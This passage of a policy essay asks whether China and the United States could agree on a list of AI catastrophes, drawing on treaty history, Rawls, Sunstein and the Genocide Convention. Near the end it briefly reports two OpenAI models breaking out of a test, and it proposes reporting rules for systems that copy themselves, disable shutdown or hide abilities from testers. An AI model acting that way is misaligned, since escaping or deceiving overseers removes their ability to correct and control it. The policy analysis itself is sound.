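The case for these controls is strongest for fraud, incitement to violence and falsehoods that cause panic, which democracies also restrict. It is much weaker for a lawful petition or an accurate account of a past protest. Officials can justify restricting those only by assuming that peaceful opposition leads to disorder, and the controls prevent citizens from openly disputing that assumption.

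### "Information security" as a precedent

In June 2009, long before ChatGPT, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, adopted an agreement on "international information security" that included a similar argument. Its members at the time were China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

Western governments usually spoke of cybersecurity, by which they meant protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion or damage. The 2009 agreement covers that too, along with terrorism and crime. The threats it names also include the spread of information harmful to other states' political and social systems, or to their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". An annex gives examples, including information that distorts a state's political system or its domestic and foreign policy. Information can count as a threat even if it is not verifiably false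 and nobody has broken into a computer.

The list of threats also includes using a dominant position in the information space against the interests of other states. If the signatories applied these definitions to AI, a popular American chatbot that gave an unflattering account of Chinese politics could count as both threats, even if it worked as its developer intended.

In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations, under which states would help curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. The United States and its allies objected that governments could use such wording to justify censorship, and the code never became a general agreement.

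The dispute returned in negotiations over a UN convention on cybercrime. Russia's 2021 draft included offenses such as inciting subversive activities. The convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 left them out and concentrated on crimes such as hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. But it also lets states request electronic evidence about other serious crimes, which it defines by the length of the possible sentence. Human rights groups warned that a government could use these requests to pursue critics if its own laws punish criticism severely enough. The convention has safeguards, including a right to refuse some requests, but their effect depends on the state that receives the request.

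### What UNESCO's members accepted, and what they do

The 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* contains the clearest international rejection of AI-enabled repression. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it. They included China, Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Turkey, but not the United States, which was not a member at the time. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It also calls on governments to ensure that companies respect freedom of expression and access to information when AI generates or moderates content.

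Surveillance in several of these states is hard to reconcile with that text. Police in Heilongjiang ordered a facial recognition system that could cover almost everyone in the province, which is mass surveillance in any ordinary sense. The same is true of the Xinjiang police app and of the cameras in Moscow's metro, which scan passengers who are not suspected of anything. The requirement to keep answers within the core socialist values is also hard to reconcile with free access to information.

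A government could reply that it has broken no promise. The Recommendation is voluntary and does not define "mass surveillance", so officials can call a citywide camera network targeted policing because they use it to look for wanted people. The meaning of "social scoring" is also open to argument. China's social credit system consists largely of blacklists, company records and local programs, and much of it neither gives each citizen a single score nor depends on AI. Kazakhstan has gone further than the Recommendation requires by banning social scoring in its AI law.

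Democracies can exploit the same vagueness, as the use of live facial recognition in London shows, but practice departs furthest from the text where citizens cannot challenge their government in court. China could accept the principle without any obligation to change what its police did, so its approval of the Recommendation is poor evidence that its government rejects AI surveillance.

### Bletchley and the promise on nuclear weapons

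In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories included China, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United States, but not Russia. They recognized that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. They named deliberate misuse and problems of control as risks, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

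The declaration also mentions disinformation. An American official could read that as including foreign interference in an election, while Chen's ministry could apply it to criticism of the Party. The declaration does not settle which reading is correct, and it does not oblige any signatory to stop or test any particular system. It is valuable because it shows that China and the United States could publicly accept loss of control as a serious problem, though it shows much less about what either would do to prevent it.

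A year later, Joe Biden and Xi accepted a narrower but clearer principle. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Because the principle applies only to that decision, it cannot be read to cover a chatbot that helps with a petition.

The principle would not prevent an AI system from misreading radar signals and leading a president to order a response to an attack that wasn't happening. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement with China did not go that far, and neither side offered a way to check compliance. The commitment was also easy to make, because a ruler who worries about coups has his own reasons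 not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said a new AI dialogue would meet by November. An incident channel can be useful even if the governments disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, since each can at least ask the other what has happened.

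Accounts of Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the phrase needs better support before anyone treats it as agreed wording. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together. Yet Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

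US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement. He said that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and did not want AI to take major military action autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still involved in the decision. Bessent also did not explain which military actions count as major.

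The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), contains neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. Xi called for the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, which might eventually include AI. Bessent may have overstated what Xi accepted, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicize it. In either case, the evidence for a shared commitment is weaker than it was in 2024, when both governments published the same principle.

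Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions rumors, ideology or political security. That is modest evidence that Beijing can discuss AI safety with Washington without asking it to endorse Chinese censorship. The two sides have not settled on a name for the technology, however. The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but in Xinhua's account of the November meeting, only Trump uses the new term, while Xi still says "artificial intelligence".

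## What a list of AI catastrophes shared by rival states could contain

China and the United States have both published one precise commitment on AI, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A longer list of catastrophes would need other outcomes that an authoritarian government and a liberal democracy both want to prevent, and both would have to understand each description to mean the same event.

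### Eight candidates compared

The table applies these conditions to eight outcomes. The answers are inferences from what governments of each kind have said and done, and from what their leaders stand to lose.

| Outcome | Would an authoritarian government list it? | Would a liberal democracy list it? | Would they mean the same event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes, though they might dispute its origin |
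| AI escaping human control | Yes | Yes | Only if the text describes the system's behavior |
| AI command of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes for the launch decision, less clearly for warning systems |
| Attack on vital infrastructure | Yes, if it is the target | Yes, if it is the target | Yes for the damage, no for which attacks are legitimate |
| AI-driven mass unrest | Yes | Only violence or covert foreign manipulation | No |
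| Overthrow of a government | Yes | Yes, if the government was elected | Rarely |
| Mass surveillance | Only by foreigners | Some would | No |
| Permanent AI-enforced dictatorship | Only one imposed from abroad | Probably | No |

Pandemics are the easiest item to agree on, because a new pathogen would kill officials and dissidents alike. Most states have already renounced biological weapons under a 1972 convention. But governments can argue for years about where a disease began, as China and the United States have over COVID-19, so a promise that applied only once everyone agreed that AI had caused an outbreak would be nearly useless. A better list would name something that people can check beforehand, such as a model's ability to help an amateur make a pathogen.

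Attacks on infrastructure would be harder to agree on, even though experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed at the United Nations in 2015 that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American networks to prepare for a future attack, which China denied. Governments fear an attack on their own power grid but may want to keep the option of attacking someone else's. They could more easily agree to list an AI system that attacks a grid without orders, since no government wants to start a war by accident.

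Authoritarian and democratic governments differ most clearly over mass unrest. An authoritarian government might call it a catastrophe if chatbots helped workers organize a peaceful general strike, which a democratic government would consider a normal part of politics.

Rival states have a little more common ground on the overthrow of governments. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed 205 of them. A dictator therefore has good reason to fear that a few officers or executives could use AI to seize power, and so does an elected president. But a general promise to prevent such coups could oblige a democracy to help keep a dictator in office.

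### Agreement without shared reasons

Rivals can want the same thing for different reasons, and political philosophy helps to explain when such an agreement will last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how citizens with incompatible religions and moral beliefs could support the same principles of justice. In an overlapping consensus, each group accepts the principles on its own moral grounds. One citizen might support religious toleration because of a belief about the nature of faith, and another because they value individual autonomy.

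Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only as long as it serves its interests. His typical example is a treaty between two states with opposing aims. One can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if one side became much stronger. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought a ruler should suppress heresy, so toleration between them would have ended once either side became dominant.

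By this standard, a catastrophe list agreed by China and the United States would be a truce, but some parts of it could last longer than others. A state that no longer feared retaliation would have much less reason to keep a promise about power grids. Military superiority doesn't protect a state from a pandemic or from an AI system that nobody can stop, so promises about these could survive a shift in power even if both sides made them purely out of self-interest. Such agreements don't fit easily into Rawls's contrast, but they are probably the best that rival states can hope for.

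Rawls also called an agreement on justice "worthless" unless people agree on how to assess evidence about whether institutions meet it. He was writing about citizens of a democracy, who share courts and newspapers. Rival states don't, so they would have to agree in advance on who may examine a suspect model and what would count as proof.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on the result in a particular case and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper principle. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species whether they value nature for its own sake, think the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or think it might yield a medicine.

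Sunstein gives the example of a commission that had to write sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they lacked the evidence to base sentences on deterrence, so they started from the average sentences that judges had given in the past. Governments that could never agree whether disorder or tyranny is worse might similarly agree on how to respond to a model that copies itself onto other people's computers.

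Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Legislators may agree that a regulation must be "reasonable" and leave officials to decide what that means. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he called such wording crucial to making constitutions. But a country with a constitution usually has courts that can settle disputes about what it means, whereas two rival states that promise to keep AI under "human control" will each interpret the promise for themselves.

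Sunstein warned that people can agree on an unjust rule. He was also writing about law within a single society, whose members have to keep living together and owe one another some respect. Negotiators can borrow his method without assuming that governments owe one another the same respect, or that a result is good because they all accept it.

### Fear of losing control as common ground

One reason for optimism about a shared list is that rulers want to stay in power. An AI system that no human could stop would remove the Communist Party from power as surely as it would an American president. A dictatorship may even be more exposed, if Harari is right that an AI would need to manipulate only one person. The Party has spent decades preventing any army, church or company from challenging it, so it has little reason to tolerate an AI system that could challenge its rule.

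The Cold War offers some encouragement because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated without approving of each other's systems. They disagreed about nearly everything, including the meaning of democracy, yet they set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 on measures to prevent accidental nuclear war. On this view, rival states need only competent self-interest to agree on a short list of disasters that would ruin both. Chinese warnings about models that resist shutdown suggest that Beijing has begun to recognize its interest in such a list.

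But a government that fears an outcome may still take the risk. Suppose that a state's own restraint lowers the chance of disaster by p, that the disaster would cost it L, and that it could gain an advantage G by pressing ahead. Self-interest favors restraint only if

pL > G.

Suppose L is 1,000 and G is 10. If the rival also holds back, restraint might lower the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth 20, more than G, so the state should hold back. If the rival races ahead, restraint might lower the risk by only half a point, which is worth 5, less than G, so the state should race too. The numbers are invented, but they show how two governments that both fear losing control could still cause it if neither has evidence that the other is holding back.

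A ruler's interests can also differ from the country's. A dictator who expects a coup next year may accept considerable risk from an AI system that would help him survive the coup.

Without inspections, a state can agree to a shared list and then secretly violate it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Soviet government meant the same thing by "biological weapon" as other states did, so clear wording was not enough to make it comply.

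The case for a short list still holds despite this reply, but only if the parties have some way to check on each other once shared fear has led them to list an item.

### When "human control" means control by the party

Skeptics think the trouble begins with the wording, because a promise of "human control" could commit one side to building what the other is trying to prevent. The Chinese Communist Party claims to represent the people, so its officials can sincerely say that an AI system that follows the Party's instructions is under human control. Many people in a liberal democracy would find a powerful AI controlled only by a small, unelected leadership almost as alarming as one that nobody controlled.

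Beijing could also use the promise against other governments by asking them to restrain a company whose chatbot helps Chinese citizens organize. A government that refused might appear to be breaking its word. The definition of "information security" that Russia, China and their neighbors adopted in 2009 is loose enough to make this a realistic worry.

Two governments can define a term differently and still agree on the cases that matter, so differing definitions are a better argument against vague words than against lists. Before signing, negotiators could ask both sides whether the agreement covers each of a set of imagined incidents. Both governments would presumably say that it covers an AI system that copied itself abroad and defeated its owner's attempts to shut it down. They might disagree about a chatbot that drafted a petition, and the negotiators would then know which words to change.

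The method has limits, because a government can give a convenient answer in the negotiating room and a different one later, and the first real incident may resemble none of the imagined ones. A written record of the answers would at least make it embarrassing for a government to change its meaning later.

### Surveillance, dictatorship and the items left out

Critics of a short list object mainly to what it would omit. Listing pandemics and rogue machines but not surveillance would imply that surveillance doesn't count as a serious danger. A government could track an entire ethnic minority with AI and still present itself as a responsible member of the agreement. Enforcement could also make surveillance easier. A system for finding dangerous models might require everyone who rents powerful computers to give their names, and the police could use the same records to find dissidents.

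Adding "social stability" to the list would do more direct harm, because governments that protect free speech would then have endorsed censorship abroad.

This objection is most serious if a permanent dictatorship belongs in the same category as human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would meet this definition, and so would a worldwide tyranny from which humanity could never recover. Even a terrible dictatorship would not meet it if people could eventually escape.

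In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why past dictatorships ended or softened. War destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to terror. People in totalitarian countries could also see that freer countries were richer. A future regime might last much longer if it solved succession and had no freer neighbors. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He acknowledged that these figures were guesses, but the gap between the last two shows how much his argument depends on world government.

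Caplan concentrated on surveillance, genetic screening and longer lives for leaders. AI could solve the succession problem more directly, because a system that enforced a founder's instructions would not age or drift from them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could keep an institution's aims unchanged for an extremely long time. They assume an AI that reliably follows its instructions, so the tyranny they describe is most likely in a world that has already learned to keep AI under control. A list of catastrophes that covered only loss of control would therefore not address it.

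Permanent dictatorship would be hard to list, partly because nobody can observe whether a dictatorship is permanent. Negotiators would have to name warning signs, such as an army whose machines obey one person, and several governments would think the signs described them. China's constitution calls the Party's leadership the defining feature of its system, so Beijing would probably read the item as an accusation.

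Rival states might accept one version, a promise not to use AI to take control of other countries, because Chinese officials fear permanent American domination and many Americans fear the Chinese equivalent. This promise would help preserve the independent states on which Caplan's lower estimate depends. It would protect governments from one another but do nothing for their citizens. It would also be a fragile truce in Rawls's sense, because a state that became strong enough to dominate the others would be the most tempted to break it.

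Defenders of a short list can reply that leaving out surveillance does not make anyone less free, and that a pandemic would kill people in Xinjiang as well as in California. They can also say that governments can pursue several agreements at once. In 1975, while it was negotiating with Washington over nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included promises on human rights. Moscow would have accepted neither agreement if it had first been required to stop being a dictatorship. Soviet dissidents set up a group to monitor whether the government kept its human rights promises. The authorities imprisoned many of the group's members, but the promises gave dissidents and foreign governments something to hold Moscow to.

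That reply defends a list that leaves things out, but not one that includes "social stability". Such a list would probably be worse than none, because other states would be supporting censorship without making anyone safer from pathogens or AI systems that escape human control.

### How political groups dropped out of the Genocide Convention

Diplomats faced a similar choice when they negotiated the Genocide Convention in 1948. Van Schaack's *The crime of political genocide* recounts that in 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously condemned the destruction of "racial, religious, political and other groups". An early draft of the treaty also protected political groups, but the final text covers only national, ethnic, racial and religious ones.

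The main objections to protecting political groups came from Eastern European governments and some Latin American ones. They argued that political groups were less stable and less homogeneous than the other groups. This has some merit, since people join and leave parties, but people also change their religion, and the treaty protects religious groups. Opponents also argued openly, in negotiations about mass murder, that protecting political groups would hamper states in dealing with subversive movements at home, which is an argument from regime security.

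The states that opposed including political groups lost at first, when the Assembly's legal committee voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, for inclusion. Cuba was among the states that wanted political groups included, according to United Nations minutes. The United States had been the main supporter of inclusion, but then asked the committee to reverse its decision because it concluded that many states would otherwise reject the treaty. On 29 November the committee removed political groups by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions.

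The concession did not immediately win the unanimity Washington wanted. The United Nations' *Hundred and Thirty-Third Meeting* (1948) records the American delegate's surprise that the Soviet Union had abstained even after the United States gave way. The Soviet Union also abstained on the committee's complete draft, because it wanted provisions the draft lacked. A week later, the General Assembly adopted the convention unanimously. No one can know whether a treaty that protected political groups would have failed. The committee's first vote suggests that it could have passed, but a state that votes for a treaty may ratify it only decades later, or never. The United States did not ratify the convention until 1988. In 1985, when the Senate had still not approved it, the Congressional Research Service (1985) listed the missing political groups among the issues in the debate.

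The omission later had consequences for victims in Cambodia, where almost a fifth of the population died under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979. Many people regard the killings as a textbook case of genocide, but Van Schaack concludes that the convention does not cover a significant portion of the deaths. In 2018 a UN-backed tribunal convicted two Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide, but only against minorities, mainly Cambodia's Vietnamese. It treated their crimes against other Cambodians mostly as crimes against humanity.

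The narrower treaty still achieved a lot. It made genocide a crime in peacetime as well as in war, denied heads of state immunity, and let states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, as Schabas explains in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. In 2007 the Court held that a state must try to prevent genocide even beyond its borders if it has influence over those committing it, and that Serbia had failed to do so over the massacre at Srebrenica. The tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia and the International Criminal Court all adopted the convention's definition unchanged.

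Schabas thinks the law of crimes against humanity has since filled most of the gaps, because states extended it in the 1990s to peacetime and to many more kinds of victims. But this took about half a century, and the definition of genocide is still disputed. Sanga (2025), in *Reconsidering the Definition of Genocide*, argues for including political groups. The precedent therefore supports accepting a narrow list, as long as somebody keeps working on the items left out.

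The 1948 negotiators also had to decide how far to restrict speech. Poland wanted the treaty to ban propaganda against racial, national and religious groups, and the Soviet Union proposed a similar clause. Before the committee dropped political groups from the treaty, Iran's delegate warned that such a ban would logically have to cover political hatred too, according to United Nations minutes. Governments could then treat ordinary struggles between parties as forbidden propaganda and use the ban as a pretext to curb the press. The final treaty punishes only "direct and public incitement" to genocide, and Schabas notes that the two adjectives limit the conflict with freedom of expression.

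### Drafting rules and two sample clauses

The 1948 debates and the elastic wording of later agreements suggest some rules for anyone drafting a catastrophe list:

- Name a physical result, such as deaths, or a behavior of the AI system that outsiders can observe.
- Leave out "stability", "public order", "harmful information" and other terms that depend on how people react to speech.
- Specify who must be able to stop the system.
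- Test the wording on sample cases in every official language, because the Chinese and English texts may differ in scope.
- Decide who may examine the evidence.

A vague clause might read: "Each party shall prevent AI from escaping human control, endangering social stability or causing other serious harm." A specific clause might read: "Each party shall prevent AI systems on its territory from helping anyone to kill 10,000 or more people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and from operating in a way that no human can stop or reverse."

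| Case | Vague clause | Specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot helps residents plan a lawful petition | A government could call it a breach | Not covered |
| An AI-made rumor starts a riot in which 20 people die | Covered | Not covered |
| A model gives a terrorist a workable plan for spreading a deadly virus | Covered | Covered |
| A model copies itself to outside servers, and engineers delete every copy the next day | Probably covered | Not covered |
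| Police use AI to track everyone in a province | Not clearly covered, and a government could defend it as protecting stability | Not covered |

A censor cannot use the specific clause. It leaves the rumor to ordinary criminal law. That is a real loss if such rumors become common, but states can deal with riots at home without a treaty.

Its handling of the escaped model is a more serious weakness, because nobody can prove that a loss of control is irreversible until it is too late to act. The two OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 would not have breached the clause, because people regained control of them. A second sentence could require each party to report, within three days, any system that copies itself without permission, disables its own shutdown or hides its abilities from testers. The parties would then learn about near misses without having to agree that a catastrophe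 had occurred.

The words "no human" are also a compromise. The clause permits a system that only a dictator can stop. To prohibit such a system, the drafters would have to say which humans should be in charge, and the two sides would then be arguing about democracy. They can agree on runaway machines because the clause leaves that question open.

The threshold of 10,000 deaths is arbitrary, and an attack that killed 9,000 people would also be horrific. But a threshold lets both sides judge an incident by counting the deaths. Without one, a government could call almost any deadly incident a catastrophe, or exclude almost any incident it found awkward.

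### Whether silence amounts to consent

A democracy that signs a list omitting surveillance has not legally approved of surveillance. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on states cannot be presumed. A treaty that doesn't mention a practice leaves states as free or as restricted as they were before. Van Schaack goes further and argues that the prohibition of genocide exists independently of the 1948 treaty, so the drafters could not make it lawful to exterminate political groups by leaving them out.

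Governments and courts can nevertheless use the record of a negotiation to interpret what an agreement leaves out. The drafters of the Genocide Convention voted against including the destruction of a group's culture, and against an amendment on driving people from their homes. Schabas reports that judges later used those debates to support excluding "ethnic cleansing" from the definition of genocide. If a democracy formally proposed adding surveillance to the list and then withdrew the proposal, another government could likewise cite the withdrawal as evidence that the parties had agreed to tolerate surveillance.

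A treaty signed at The Hague in 1899 suggests a remedy. The governments there could not agree on every rule of war, so they added a paragraph declaring that in cases the rules did not cover, people remained under the protection of the principles of international law. It is now called the Martens clause, after the Russian diplomat who proposed it. A catastrophe list could similarly state that it does not affect existing human rights obligations, and that no party may cite it to justify restricting peaceful expression or assembly. An authoritarian government might refuse to sign such a statement. Its refusal would suggest that it had other aims for the list, since a government that only wanted to prevent pandemics and uncontrolled AI would lose nothing by signing.

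The sentence would preserve a state's existing obligations, so how much it would protect people depends on what those obligations are. Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Turkey are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, and the UNESCO recommendation against mass surveillance is voluntary, so the sentence would give people in China little protection.

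An agreement's silence about repression comes closest to consent when the agreement also involves practical help. Two governments that warn each other about an escaped model leave dissidents no worse off. But if a democracy gave its partner software for tracing unregistered AI systems, and the partner's police used it to find people running uncensored chatbots at home, the democracy would share responsibility for the arrests, even though the treaty never mentioned them.
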